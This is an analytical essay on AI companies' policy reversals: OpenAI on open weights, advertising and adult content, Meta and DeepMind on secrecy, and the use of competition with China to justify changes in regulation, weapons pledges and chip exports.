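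Sutskever said in 2023 that OpenAI had been wrong to favor openness, and Altman said in 2025 that it had been wrong to be so closed. These statements do not strictly conflict, because a company could be right to share its weaker models and withhold its strongest ones. OpenAI's position may also have changed without either man changing his mind much, since Sutskever left in May 2024 and Altman had wanted to release an open model in 2022.

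Altman's phrase also suggests more regret than the record supports. DeepSeek's success may have made closed models a worse strategy, in which case OpenAI's earlier policy need not have been a mistake. If the policy had been wrong all along, Altman had good reason to say so before a competitor's open model became popular.

### What became of the safety argument

Sutskever told Vincent that within a few years it would be "completely obvious to everyone that open-sourcing AI is just not wise". Less than two and a half years later, OpenAI, which he had since left, was releasing open weights again. But it had not dropped the safety argument entirely. Altman delayed the release in July 2025 for further tests, pointing out that nobody can take weights back once they are out.

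To check the risk, Eric Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI trained the larger gpt-oss model to be as good as possible at biology tasks related to creating threats and at hacking challenges, as a malicious user might. They reported the results in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025). The altered model still did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that fell below the company's threshold for high risk in both areas. It might have added slightly to what people could already do in biology with other open models.

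OpenAI had thus replaced a general objection to open-sourcing with a question about how much danger each release adds. That is a reasonable question, and the answer depends on what others have already released. Suppose existing open models create a 5% chance of a serious attack in the next year, and a new one would raise it to 5.5%. If ten labs each release a model that adds half a percentage point, the risk doubles to 10%, even though each lab can truthfully say that it added very little.

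Meanwhile, the case for keeping the most capable models closed has become stronger. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* said that the company's Astra model could, with the right tools and access, find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them. This is the sort of capability Sutskever had in mind in 2023 when he said that it would one day be easy to do great harm with such models. That prediction has held up much better than his prediction about what everyone would think, which was wrong.

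### The dispute over GPT-2

In March 2025, between Altman's remark and the release of gpt-oss, OpenAI gave a new account of its caution over GPT-2. It wrote in *How we think about safety and alignment* that it used to expect AGI to arrive in a sudden jump. On that view, developers can only practice for that moment, so they should treat present systems with "outsized caution relative to their apparent power", as OpenAI said it had done when it held back GPT-2 over concerns about misuse. It now expected gradual progress and favored "iterative deployment", which means releasing systems, watching how people use them and improving the safeguards.

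Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, had helped decide how to release GPT-2, and he objected publicly to the company's new account. In *OpenAI's ex-policy lead accuses the company of 'rewriting' its AI safety history*, Nolan (2025) reports that Brundage called the release "100% consistent" with iterative deployment, because OpenAI had released the model in steps and shared lessons at each one. Brundage said that none of this had depended on expecting a sudden jump. He feared that the new account would put the burden of proof on anyone who urged caution, so that OpenAI would keep releasing models unless somebody had overwhelming evidence of imminent danger.

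The record favors Brundage. OpenAI named misuse as its concern in both 2019 and 2025, and people can misuse a text generator whether AGI arrives suddenly or gradually. A belief in sudden jumps could still have made some of OpenAI's leaders more cautious, since Sutskever had taken the possibility seriously in 2016. Brundage had a personal interest in defending a decision he had worked on, but OpenAI had a commercial interest in making its old caution look outdated.

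OpenAI may have softened its account. Zvi's *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy* quotes what is probably an earlier version, in which OpenAI called its caution "disproportionate" and said it "didn't release" GPT-2. OpenAI now says, more accurately, that it "initially" didn't.

In *Our principles*, Altman (2026) calls the worry about GPT-2 "obviously in retrospect" misplaced, but he also credits it with leading OpenAI to iterative deployment, and so accepts part of Brundage's history. The lack of a disaster does not show that the caution was unjustified, just as the safe arrival of Clifford's ship did not justify its owner's confidence. If OpenAI had put the chance of serious misuse at 5%, a delay of a few months could have been sensible even though the worry would probably turn out to be unfounded.

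Robert Trager, co-director of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, told Nolan that iterative deployment works best when a developer releases models often and changes little each time. It also works better for models on a company's own servers than for open weights, because the company can correct a model it hosts after seeing how people misuse it. OpenAI's two changes of direction in 2025 were therefore in tension, since the more it relied on learning from use, the more cautious it should have been about releases it could not undo.

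### Meta and Google DeepMind

Meta was the main American champion of open weights while OpenAI was becoming less open. In a July 2024 letter, Mark Zuckerberg argued that open models would be safer than closed ones, and noted that releasing them did not undercut Meta's revenue because the company did not make its money by selling access to AI. That April, he had told Dwarkesh Patel that Meta would stop releasing its models openly if a change in their capabilities made sharing them irresponsible.

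In July 2025 Zuckerberg wrote that superintelligence would raise new safety concerns and that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source". He told investors that his thinking had not particularly changed, since Meta had never released everything. When Meta launched Muse Spark, the first model from its new superintelligence lab, in April 2026, it kept the weights private but said it hoped to open later versions.

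Zuckerberg had left room for this change, but his condition was as vague as Altman's promise to change course "at some point", and he didn't say which capability had met it. By then, Meta was spending far more on AI and had more reason to want a return. Zuckerberg had been candid about Meta's interests in 2024, when he argued that openness cost the company little. That makes it easier to suspect that Meta became less open when openness began to cost more.

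Google DeepMind had less to reverse. Hassabis had argued against open-sourcing AI in his message of January 2016, when OpenAI was competing with him for researchers and he had a commercial reason to dislike its policy. His lab still published a great deal. In April 2025 the *Financial Times*, citing current and former researchers, reported that DeepMind had introduced stricter vetting and a six-month delay for "strategic" papers on generative AI. The company said its teams could still publish. Google releases the weights of its smaller Gemma models but has kept those of its leading Gemini models private.

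All three companies now guard their strongest models, although they started from different positions and described the risks differently. Their shared interest in protecting expensive research explains this well. If all three had discovered that the models had become dangerous, that would also explain it, but not why DeepMind's researchers described the new rules as a way to protect the company's competitive edge.

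### The eight tests applied to OpenAI's two reversals

The timing is evidence against safety being the main reason for OpenAI's turn against open publication in 2023. The belief about safety dated from 2016, while the competitive pressure was new. OpenAI had begun negotiating a $10 billion investment from Microsoft in the summer of 2022, according to a filing by Musk's lawyers that Heath quotes. Altman's 2025 remark came soon after DeepSeek's success, so competition is again the likelier trigger, though his 2022 email shows that he had already considered an open model.

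The safety argument is very unlikely to have been a pretext, because Sutskever made it privately to colleagues long before OpenAI had a product to protect. The private record also shows him and Altman thinking of open models as a weapon against competitors.

Neither reversal passes the test of **cost**. Secrecy protected a valuable product, and Sutskever held about $4 billion of vested OpenAI shares by November 2023. Releasing gpt-oss gave away something valuable, but OpenAI kept its best models private and could hope to win back developers.

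OpenAI is moderately consistent if its principle is that only the strongest models need protection. That principle fits its decisions to withhold GPT-4's details and release gpt-oss, and even the open model Altman proposed in 2022. It does not explain why OpenAI's main reason for withholding GPT-4's details was competition.

OpenAI had stated in advance that secrecy was permissible for safety but not for private benefit. It set no condition for returning to open weights. In 2026 Altman promised to be transparent about "when, how, and why our operating principles change", and outsiders can hold him to that promise if OpenAI changes course again.

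OpenAI's Charter correctly predicted that the company would publish less, but OpenAI controlled that outcome. Sutskever wrongly predicted a consensus against open-sourcing, which was a better test because he did not control whether one formed.

Outside observers were divided over OpenAI's secrecy in 2023. Jess Whittlestone, head of AI policy at a British think tank, told Vincent that OpenAI had good reasons for it, but thought that individual companies should not make such decisions. Ben Schmidt of Nomic AI, which had its own commercial interests, objected that without knowing GPT-4's training data, nobody could tell where the model would fail.

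OpenAI does worst on accuracy about the past. The statement "We were wrong" concealed a plan to become less open. OpenAI's 2025 account of GPT-2 kept the original concern about misuse, but attributed the company's caution to a belief in sudden jumps in AI capabilities. OpenAI had since given up that belief, so the caution looked obsolete.

Sutskever's ranking of his reasons is the best piece of evidence about OpenAI's motives in 2023. He had little to gain by placing safety second, since it was the more flattering reason. Competition was probably the actual reason for GPT-4's secrecy, while the safety argument was a sincere belief that OpenAI would have acted on later anyway. The return to open weights looks more like a response to changed circumstances than the discovery of an old mistake, and Altman could have defended it that way without appealing to history.

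## Advertising and adult content in ChatGPT

OpenAI's reversals on advertising and erotica depended less on facts about AI than its reversals on compute and secrecy did. Its leaders already knew that ads bring in money and that some adults want erotica. They had to decide how much they disliked these products and what would make them worth offering anyway. A change of preference is harder to check than a change of belief, because people can sincerely change a preference without new evidence.

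### How Altman came round to ads

Altman never ruled out advertising. In May 2023 he told the US Senate that OpenAI was not trying to make people use ChatGPT more and would "love it if they use it less", because the company was short of chips. But when Senator Cory Booker asked whether OpenAI would ever run ads, he answered, "I wouldn't say never," according to Rappler (2023).

A year later, Altman sounded more hostile to ads. In a talk at Harvard, he said that he hated them, that combining them with AI was "uniquely unsettling", and that he saw them as a "last resort". He called this a personal bias, but also argued that ads "somewhat fundamentally misalign a user's incentives" with those of the company providing the service. He planned for rich users to pay so that others could use ChatGPT for free. Tubefilter's *OpenAI’s CEO said ads were a “last resort” business model* (2026) dates the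 talk to October 2024, but Harvard Gazette's *Did student or ChatGPT write that paper* (2024) reported on his visit that May.

eWeek's *OpenAI’s CFO Discusses Potential ChatGPT Ads While CEO Calls It ‘Last Resort’* (2024) reported that OpenAI's chief financial officer was openly discussing ads by December 2024. In March 2025, the business analyst Ben Thompson told Altman that serving billions of consumers meant advertising. "I hope not. I'm not opposed," Altman replied in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI CEO Sam Altman*. He was more interested in charging for AI agents, or in taking a fee of about 2% when users bought something they had found through ChatGPT. When Altman added that he didn't like ads that much, Thompson said that Mark Zuckerberg hadn't either, but had found someone else to handle them.

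Later that year, OpenAI put Fidji Simo in charge of its products. She had led advertising in Facebook's mobile news feed, according to TBPN Digest's *ChatGPT's ad launch mirrors Netflix's slow start* (2026). In October the economist Tyler Cowen asked Altman what an ad in ChatGPT would look like. Altman said he had no idea. He said he was good at "not doing the things I don't want to do", and that "the world expert" now running product strategy would figure it out (Conversations with Tyler's *Sam Altman on Trust, Persuasion, and the Future of Intelligence* (2025)). This is close to what Thompson had described. OpenAI could start selling ads without Altman coming to like them if he delegated the job to someone who did.

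Simo's job covers much more than ads, so her appointment does not prove that OpenAI had already decided to sell them. OpenAI's budget is better evidence, because by October 2025 an internal document included an expected $1 billion from "free user monetization" in 2026, according to Search Engine Land's *Sam Altman’s ChatGPT pivot*.

Altman gave his own explanation that month, telling Thompson that Instagram's ads had led him to think "maybe ads don't always suck" because they had shown him things he was glad to buy (Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI CEO Sam Altman About DevDay*). Until then, he had seen online ads as a sort of tax.

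That may well be true, but it addresses only half of what he said at Harvard. Enjoying Instagram's ads is a good reason to stop hating ads, but not to think that they leave a company's incentives aligned with its users', since a company can show people useful ads and still profit from keeping them scrolling. In the same interview, Altman said that economic incentives had pulled social networks toward becoming entertainment products. He didn't say when he had started to like Instagram's ads, which had been running for more than ten years when he spoke at Harvard.

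### Whether the last resort had arrived

In January 2026 Simo announced that OpenAI would test ads in the United States on ChatGPT's free tier and on Go, an $8-a-month plan. The test began on February 9. In May OpenAI opened a self-service platform, Ads Manager, to smaller businesses, and by October it had more than 100,000 advertisers and ads in 83 countries (The Information's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Ads to 26 More Countries*). By the end of August, ads were bringing in revenue at an annual rate of $1 billion. In early December the finance chief, Sarah Friar, said the rate had been $2 billion before the holidays and had reached $3 billion after Cyber Monday, though EconoTimes' *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate* (2026) cautions that the holiday peak may not last.

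"Last resort" most naturally means that OpenAI would turn to ads only if its preferred sources of money were not enough. If it was a prediction that OpenAI would never need ads, it was wrong. It was not a promise, because Altman kept saying that he might change course.

There is evidence that subscriptions were not enough to cover OpenAI's costs. *OpenAI's New Business Model* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, reports that internal documents projected a loss of $14 billion in 2026. Only about 5% of ChatGPT's 800 million users were paying in October 2025, so under Altman's Harvard plan each paying user would have had to support about 19 others.

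But OpenAI still had other options. In the January announcement, Simo called its subscription and enterprise businesses "already strong" and presented ads as part of "a diverse revenue model". A few months earlier, OpenAI had introduced purchases inside ChatGPT, the kind of business Altman preferred. It could also have raised prices, tightened the limits on free use or spent less on chips.

Ad revenue was also too small to rescue the company in 2026. If it rose steadily between the dates for which OpenAI has given figures, ads will bring in roughly $0.9 billion this year, or about 6% of the projected loss. OpenAI was building a business that might become large, and it started well before it was desperate. The condition was therefore met only in the weak sense that OpenAI wanted more money than its other products brought in, which would be true every year of a lab that can always use more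 chips.

OpenAI said it was introducing ads so that more people could use ChatGPT with fewer limits or without paying. The option for free users to turn ads off in exchange for fewer daily messages supports this explanation, because it let them see what the ads were paying for. The explanation fits Go less well, because its subscribers already pay and still see ads.

Ad revenue at a rate of $3 billion a year, spread over more than a billion weekly users, comes to less than $3 per user, compared with $96 a year from a Go subscriber. That could still pay for a useful amount of extra computing. To check the claim, an outsider would want to know how far OpenAI raised the limits on free use as ad revenue grew. *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026), OpenAI's progress report of August 31, does not include those figures.

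### The limits OpenAI set on its ads

OpenAI published principles for its ads in January and added details in *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026) when the test began. Its later statements show how the ad system changed.

| Limit stated in January or February 2026 | Position by October 2026 |
|---|---|
| Ads do not influence ChatGPT's answers | OpenAI says that ad selection runs separately from the system that writes answers |
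| Advertisers receive only aggregate information, such as numbers of views or clicks | Advertisers can also measure purchases and aim ads at custom audiences |
| During the test, the ad most relevant to the chat appears first | Advertisers compete in auctions |
| During the test, no ads appear near health, mental health or politics | OpenAI's August report does not mention this limit |

The evidence that ads don't affect ChatGPT's answers comes from OpenAI, which described its design in October (EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026)). The company has a strong commercial reason to keep ads from influencing answers. Altman told Cowen that taking payment to rank a worse hotel above a better one would probably be "catastrophic" for users' relationship with ChatGPT. A bias too slight for users to notice would be less risky for OpenAI, but researchers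 could look for one by asking the same shopping questions from accounts with and without ads.

OpenAI has probably kept to the letter of its limit on data but not to its spirit. It now offers advertisers a "pixel", code on their own websites that reports what visitors do there, and a similar tool for their servers. Both mainly send information to OpenAI, so advertisers can use them without seeing anyone's conversations. Custom audiences usually work from an advertiser's own list of customers, but OpenAI has not explained how the "guardrails to prevent narrow ads targeting" it promised in February apply to such lists. In January, Tubefilter reported that OpenAI would not track purchases, while asking for about three times what Meta charged per view. Advertisers paying that much were always likely to demand proof that the ads worked.

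*OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads* (Osmundson, 2026) describes the ad auctions. An auction can take both money and relevance into account, so these need not put money ahead of relevance. But they give OpenAI a reason to care how much each ad pays, which it had left out of its account in February.

OpenAI committed to its limit on sensitive subjects only "during our test," so it could drop the limit afterward without breaking a promise. It also said in January that it did not optimize for time spent in ChatGPT. In most campaigns, advertisers now pay per click or for results rather than per view, which makes idle scrolling less valuable, but longer conversations still create more places to put an ad. In March, six weeks into the test, OpenAI reported "no impact on consumer trust metrics" but did not publish the metrics.

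### Erotica for verified adults

404 Media's *OpenAI Catches Up to AI Market Reality* recounts an August 2025 interview in which the video journalist Cleo Abram asked Altman for a decision that had been best for the world but not for winning the AI race. He answered that OpenAI avoided things that would "juice growth or revenue" at the expense of its users' long-term interests, and that he was proud of how little such things distracted the company. When Abram pressed him for an example, he thought for five seconds and said, "Well, we haven't put a sex bot avatar in ChatGPT yet."

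Altman went further at a dinner with reporters that month, saying that other companies would make "Japanese anime sex bots" but "You will not see us do that" (PC Gamer's *You will definitely see some companies go make Japanese anime sex bots*). Musk's xAI had released an anime companion in July, so Altman was also criticizing a rival.

On October 14, Altman wrote that OpenAI had made ChatGPT restrictive out of concern about mental health problems, and that this had made it less enjoyable for many users without such problems (SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman says ChatGPT will become friendly again* (2025)). He said OpenAI would now relax the restrictions and, in December, allow "erotica for verified adults" under its principle to "treat adult users like adults". Futurism's *A Company of Integrity* (2025) reported that guidelines OpenAI issued to developers earlier that month had already promised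 to support mature apps once "appropriate age verification and controls are in place".

The announcement caused an uproar, and Altman responded that OpenAI was "not the elected moral police of the world". He told Cowen he had written the post quickly and expected it to be a nonissue. He also said the principle covered only adults "of sound mind".

Altman did not contradict himself outright, because written erotica is different from an avatar. Amanda Askell, who works on ethical questions at Anthropic, drew a related distinction that week. She worried more about AI romantic relationships than about erotica, because such relationships could leave users vulnerable to the company that runs the AI. Altman could have rejected romantic companions in August and accepted erotic fiction in October. But he also promised that the new ChatGPT would behave like a friend and be very "human-like" for users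 who wanted that, and a friendly, human-like chatbot that writes erotica is close to a companion.

OpenAI missed its December date for adult mode, then delayed the launch again in March 2026 to focus on higher priorities. Later that month it shelved the plan indefinitely. Its well-being advisers had unanimously opposed the plan, and one warned of a "sexy suicide coach", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI halts "Adult Mode" as advisors, investors, and employees raise red flags*. At the time, OpenAI faced at least eight lawsuits alleging that ChatGPT had contributed to users' deaths.

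The company's age check also mistook about 12% of minors for adults. With 100 million minors using ChatGPT each week, this error rate could have given some 12 million of them access to erotica. Altman had promised erotica for "verified" adults, but the system predicted users' ages instead of checking their identity.

OpenAI also had commercial reasons to shelve the erotic model. The Next Web reported that investors saw little money in erotica and wanted OpenAI to combine ChatGPT with its coding tools in a "super app" for business. OpenAI closed its video app, Sora, in the same week. A spokesperson described the erotic model as "on hold" (Business Today's *OpenAI shelves erotic chatbot plans indefinitely amid safety fears, investor pushback* (2026)), and it was still on hold in September.

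### Comparing the two reversals

The timing of Altman's reversal on advertising is weak evidence of whether he changed his mind or rationalized the decision. He praised Instagram's ads in mid-2025, before he credited them with changing his mind, but OpenAI was losing money throughout. For erotica, the new fact he cited was better protection of mental health. He announced that change less than two months after the parents of a 16-year-old who had died by suicide sued OpenAI, which left little time to learn whether new safeguards worked.

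There is little private evidence about either decision. The budget confirms that OpenAI was counting on free users for revenue, but no published message shows what Altman told colleagues about ads. The leaks about erotica mostly concern objections to it, so they are better evidence of why OpenAI stopped than of why it started.

Neither outcome cost OpenAI much money, since ads bring in revenue and shelving erotica gave up little. Even the restraint Altman described in August may have cost less than it sounded, because investors later expected erotica to earn little.

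The principle of treating adults like adults can explain part of the retreat, since it allows OpenAI to protect minors and refuse to produce illegal material. But OpenAI also said it wanted long-term research on explicit chats and emotional attachment before deciding. If adults have a right to choose for themselves, uncertainty about whether they might become attached is not enough reason to refuse them. Altman's asterisk would cover these users only if it applied to anyone who might become too attached to a chatbot, which would leave little of the principle.

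OpenAI did better at setting conditions in advance and keeping to them with erotica than with ads. It had said it would allow mature content only with adequate age checks, and it did not launch the feature because the checks were not good enough. Sam Altman had called ads a "last resort", but he never specified what would count as having no other option.

People who looked at the business model made the better forecasts. Thompson expected ads in March 2025. In October the advertising analyst Eric Seufert called them inevitable, comparing Altman's praise of Instagram with a remark Netflix's finance chief made eight months before Netflix launched ads (TBPN Digest's *OpenAI running ads is inevitable* (2025)). OpenAI announced its ads three months later. This shows that OpenAI's need for revenue predicted its policy better than Altman's dislike of ads did, but it doesn't show that his judgment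 was biased. Altman was right that ads would not be OpenAI's biggest source of revenue. Even at $3 billion a year, they are less than a tenth of the roughly $35 billion in revenue it expects in 2026. He was wrong to be confident about keeping minors away from erotica, as the investor Mark Cuban had warned, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez.

Few disinterested observers supported either change. Thompson and Seufert argued that ads were good business, which nobody disputed, but they did not argue that Altman had been wrong to worry about incentives. The advisers' opposition to erotica carries more weight because they were advising the company on well-being rather than revenue.

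Altman was fairly accurate about the past. He admitted that he had disliked ads, and when he started to tell Cowen that ChatGPT had once been freer, he stopped and called that "not totally fair". OpenAI was less forthcoming in its January announcement, which presented ads as an extension of the company's mission without mentioning that its chief executive had argued against them.

Altman's taste in ads may have changed, but the need for revenue more likely drove OpenAI's decision. In the earlier model, R rose, while Altman offered no evidence that p, the chance of misaligned incentives, had fallen. OpenAI may also sincerely want to widen access. So far the ads have served both aims, so their success doesn't show which one OpenAI would put first if they conflicted.

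OpenAI did not hold to its principle of treating adults like adults when it met opposition. It may still have been sincere, because someone can believe in adults' freedom and also think it does not justify exposing millions of minors to adult content. But its commitment to the principle was not strong enough for it to release an unprofitable product despite serious objections. We would have learned much more about how seriously OpenAI took those objections if investors had expected erotica to earn billions.

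## Competition with China as a reason for changing course

OpenAI defended ads and erotica by citing benefits to its users. For other reversals, labs have argued that if an American company holds back, a Chinese one may overtake it. In the earlier model, this is a claim about changed circumstances, since a restraint puts a company at a greater disadvantage as a rival gets closer. Outsiders can check part of the claim by testing how good Chinese models are.

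### The argument and what it leaves out

As a reason for dropping a restraint, the argument needs four premises:

1. A Chinese lead in AI would be worse than an American one.
2. The restraint slows the American lab.
3. Slowing that lab materially raises the chance of a Chinese lead.
4. No cheaper remedy would protect the American lead.

Few people in American politics or at American labs dispute the first premise. Senator Christopher Coons told a hearing in May 2023 that China insists on AI that reinforces the core values of its Communist Party, according to Hendrix's *Transcript* (2023). Chinese companies help China's army use AI for tasks such as designing underwater drones.

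How much worse a Chinese lead would be depends on what China leads in. Kyle Chan wrote in testimony to a House committee that Chinese policymakers are not aiming for AGI but want to use AI throughout the economy, in manufacturing, health care and government services, although the military and security agencies have long wanted it too. A "lead" can therefore mean having the most capable models, the most customers or the best-equipped army. When a rule delays a model's release, the lab loses customers straight away, but it can keep improving its technology while it waits. Someone who starts from the danger of a Chinese superintelligence and then points to lost sales is making a different argument.

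Labs tend to skip the fourth premise. They could protect their lead by guarding their models better against theft, and governments could restrict China's supply of chips or negotiate common rules.

Even if all four premises are true, the restraint may be worth keeping. Suppose a Chinese lead would do 100 units of harm, and a safety rule raises the chance of that lead from 20% to 22%. The rule adds 2 units of expected harm. If it also lowers the chance of an equally harmful accident from 10% to 5%, it removes 5 units, so dropping it would be a mistake.

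### The size of the American lead

Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one index and finds that every model at the frontier since 2023 has been American. Chinese models have trailed by seven months on average, with a range of four to 14 months. CAISI, a US government testing center, put DeepSeek's V4 Pro at the level of GPT-5, which was eight months older, and reported that the gap was widening. The Decoder cautions that CAISI probably has a political agenda, and that independent measurements show a roughly constant gap.

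Stanford University's 2026 AI Index concluded instead that the gap "has effectively closed". Business Today (2026) reported that Anthropic's best model led by 2.7% in March 2026, and that the United States and China had traded the lead several times since early 2025. In May 2023, the American lead had been between 17.5 and 31.6 percentage points, according to The Next Web's *Stanford’s AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026).

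These findings conflict less than they seem to, because Stanford reports a difference in scores and Epoch AI reports a difference in time, and two models with similar scores can still be months apart. The current gap is probably at the low end of Epoch AI's range. In Epoch AI's comparison, the best open-weight models have lagged the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026, and the strongest open models are mostly Chinese.

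A gap of four to seven months is small enough for a long delay to matter. If the government took 30 days to review each new model, and a lab could not start training its next model until the last one was cleared, four reviews would use up a four-month lead. If the lab could train the next model during the review, each release would come a month late, but the delays would not add up. OpenAI stayed ahead even though it chose to spend more than six months testing GPT-4 before releasing it.

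The narrowing of the gap is also hard to blame on regulation. Chinese labs caught up while the United States had no licensing system and 23 times China's private investment in AI. The investment comparison leaves out government money, and none of this shows that licensing would have been harmless.

### Musk's email of July 2017

On July 21, 2017, Musk sent Brockman and Sutskever a *New York Times* article about China's plan to become the world leader in AI by 2030. "They will do whatever it takes to obtain what we develop," he wrote. He called this "maybe another reason to change course". Brockman replied the same day that he agreed completely, and that OpenAI should become a for-profit company in 2018, working on AI and hardware.

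They had started discussing this before the article appeared, as Musk acknowledged with the word "another". Eight days earlier, Brockman had reported on a meeting in which Musk said that a nonprofit structure "may not be the right one now", and added that he and Sutskever agreed "for a number of reasons". When Musk decided in August that it was time for OpenAI's next step, he called its victory at Dota "the triggering event".

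Musk's worry was also not an obvious reason to form a for-profit company. If China would do whatever it took to obtain OpenAI's work, the obvious responses were to publish less and improve security. A richer company could have afforded better security, but neither Musk nor Brockman made that argument in the published part of their exchange. OpenAI blacked out the rest of Brockman's reply.

OpenAI used a similar argument when it published these emails in December 2024. While disputing Musk's lawsuit over its structure, it wrote that it was "critical for the U.S. to remain the global leader in AI". It did not explain why American leadership required that structure.

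### Altman before the Senate, 2023 and 2025

In May 2023, Altman gave the Senate a three-part plan. A new agency would license "any effort above a certain scale of capabilities" and could take the license away. Models would have to pass specific safety tests before release, and independent experts would audit them. When Senator Peter Welch compared this to licensing a nuclear reactor, Altman called it "a great analogy".

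Altman supported licensing even though he already knew the main objection to it, which was competition with China. When Welch asked what could go wrong with a licensing agency, the first danger Altman named was slowing American industry so much that "China or somebody else makes faster progress". He also told Senator Lindsey Graham that any standards needed to have a global effect.

Two years later, Senator Ted Cruz asked how harmful it would be to "winning the race for AI" if America followed the European Union and created a "heavy-handed prior approval" process. Altman answered, "I think that would be disastrous," according to the machine transcript on Coconote.

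Cruz's wording encouraged that answer, and someone can support licensing while opposing a heavy-handed version of it. But Altman's own plan had also required approval before release. He also showed little enthusiasm for a much milder idea, having the National Institute of Standards and Technology set standards for AI. When Senator Maria Cantwell asked whether it should, the other three witnesses said yes, while Altman said, "I don't think we need it. It can be helpful." Lima-Strong's *Transcript* (2025) also records him saying that some guardrails were needed and that he favored "sensible regulation that does not slow us down".

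Chinese models were much closer to American ones than in 2023, which supports Altman's case, because any given delay is more dangerous when the lead is smaller. Altman told Cruz that America was ahead by "not a huge amount of time", as Goldman (2025) reported in *Sam Altman urges lawmakers against regulations*.

However, in 2023 Altman had told Senator Mazie Hirono that licensing was meant for the approach to AGI, not for the models of that time. By 2025 the models were far more capable, so by his own reasoning the case for licensing was stronger. He could have argued that China's progress outweighed this, but he did not discuss the trade-off. Goldman noticed that his testimony hardly mentioned AI safety, which he had raised dozens of times in 2023.

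Altman's audience had also changed. Donald Trump had returned to the White House promising to remove barriers to AI, and Cruz, who chaired the hearing, opened it by attacking President Biden's rules. Zvi's *A Live Look at the Senate AI Hearing* guesses that Altman was trying to "represent his business and fit in with the vibes". The election and DeepSeek's success came within three months of each other, so we can't tell from the timing which mattered more. OpenAI had opposed a California safety bill in August 2024, before either event, but partly because it thought such rules should be federal.

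Altman has since become friendlier to government review. In September 2026, he called the Trump administration's examination of OpenAI's Astra model a "productive process", according to Axios' *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances* (2026). The administration's framework can give officials access to a model for up to 30 days before release. Altman was speaking to Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, so the praise also suited his audience. The review is voluntary, so praising it does not contradict what he told Cruz. But if OpenAI can accept a review of up to a month without endangering America's lead, it is harder to argue that review before release in itself threatens that lead.

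### Google's pledge on weapons

In 2018 Google promised not to pursue weapons, or other technologies "whose principal purpose or implementation" was to injure people. It also ruled out surveillance "violating internationally accepted norms". Newsio (2025) reported in February that Google had removed both promises from its AI principles.

Google explained the new principles in *Responsible AI*, a blog post by Demis Hassabis and the senior executive James Manyika. They wrote that there was "a global competition taking place for AI leadership", that democracies should lead it, and that companies sharing democratic values should help create AI that "supports national security". They did not name China, although readers could easily guess which competitor they had in mind. They also did not mention weapons or say that the company was withdrawing a promise.

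A ban on weapons work does not obviously slow the development of better models, because it limits what a company sells rather than what it can learn. The argument from competition makes more sense if the competition is military. If China's military uses the best Chinese AI, the United States may be less safe when a leading American developer refuses to help the US military. That is a serious argument, but Google did not state it explicitly or explain why other American suppliers would not be enough.

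Competition explains the change on surveillance even less well. A company that wants democracies to lead because they respect human rights has no obvious reason to drop its promise to avoid abusive surveillance. Google said its work would stay consistent with "widely accepted principles of international law and human rights", so it kept a general commitment after dropping the specific one.

Human Rights Watch (2025) called the change "stark" and noted that Google's workers had at least been able to cite the old principles when they objected to a project. Fortune (2025) recounts that Google published those principles in response to employee protests against its work on a Pentagon project to help weapons systems identify targets, and that it then left the project. Google may therefore have adopted the pledge to calm its employees as much as from conviction. If so, it may have dropped the pledge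 because the pressure on it had changed, rather than its beliefs.

Anthropic drew a different conclusion from a similar premise. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (February 2026), Amodei stressed the "existential importance" of using AI to defeat "autocratic adversaries". Yet he refused to let the department, formerly the Department of Defense, use Claude for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, even though it had threatened to drop Anthropic and label it a security risk. He left open the future use of fully autonomous weapons but said that current AI was too unreliable for them. His position shows that someone can take the competition seriously and still keep specific limits on military work.

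### One premise, many policies

Critics can fairly point out that companies have used competition with China, or with authoritarian states generally, to defend very different policies.

| Policy | Who supported it | How it was connected to the competition |
|---|---|---|
| A for-profit OpenAI | Musk and Brockman, 2017 | China would do whatever it took to obtain OpenAI's work |
| Licensing of powerful models | Altman, 2023 | The rules should reach other countries and must not slow America too much |
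| Light regulation | Altman, 2025 | Heavy rules would cost America its lead |
| Open weights | Altman, 2025 | Otherwise the world would build mostly on Chinese open models |
| No specific ban on weapons work | Google, 2025 | Democracies should lead, and companies should support national security |
| Strict controls on chip exports | Anthropic | Fewer chips would slow Chinese developers |
| Wider chip exports | Nvidia and AMD | Buyers who cannot get American chips will turn to Chinese ones |

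Musk's fear of theft would also have supported secrecy, the opposite of releasing weights.

The best defense is that the same concern can justify different policies in different circumstances. OpenAI can defend its mix of open and closed models this way. A company can also want light rules for American labs and strict controls on chips for Chinese ones, since both would widen America's lead.

This defense works for most of the entries in the table, but it makes the argument less informative. If a lab would mention China just as readily whether or not the concern had driven its decision, we can't infer its motives from the mention. We learn more when the concern would lead a lab to do something expensive, or when two companies draw opposite conclusions from it because they disagree about a fact.

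### The dispute over chips

Anthropic and Nvidia, which designs most of the chips that train frontier models, disagree about the effects of restricting chip exports to China. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argues that the restrictions preserve democracies' advantage in AI. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in May 2025 that they had failed, because they had cost American companies sales and encouraged Chinese competitors. That spring, Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge after Washington restricted a chip that Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market.

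Lisa Su, who runs Nvidia's rival AMD, made a milder version of the same case at the 2025 hearing. She accepted that national security required some controls. But she warned that if other countries could not get American technology, they would adopt alternatives that might be worse at first but would improve with use.

Companies on both sides of the debate over chip export controls have a commercial interest in their position. Nvidia and AMD want to sell chips. Anthropic competes with Chinese labs that need them, and chips that Nvidia cannot sell in China may become available to American buyers. Supporting the controls hurts Anthropic's rivals and does Anthropic little harm, so its support is weak evidence of sincerity. Nvidia's opposition is equally weak evidence that the controls fail.

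However, a company's interests do not predict every view its leaders hold. OpenAI also buys enormous numbers of chips and competes with Chinese labs, but Altman doubted that the export controls would work. "You can export-control one thing, but maybe not the right thing," he said, according to The Standard. He thought people might build their own factories or find workarounds.

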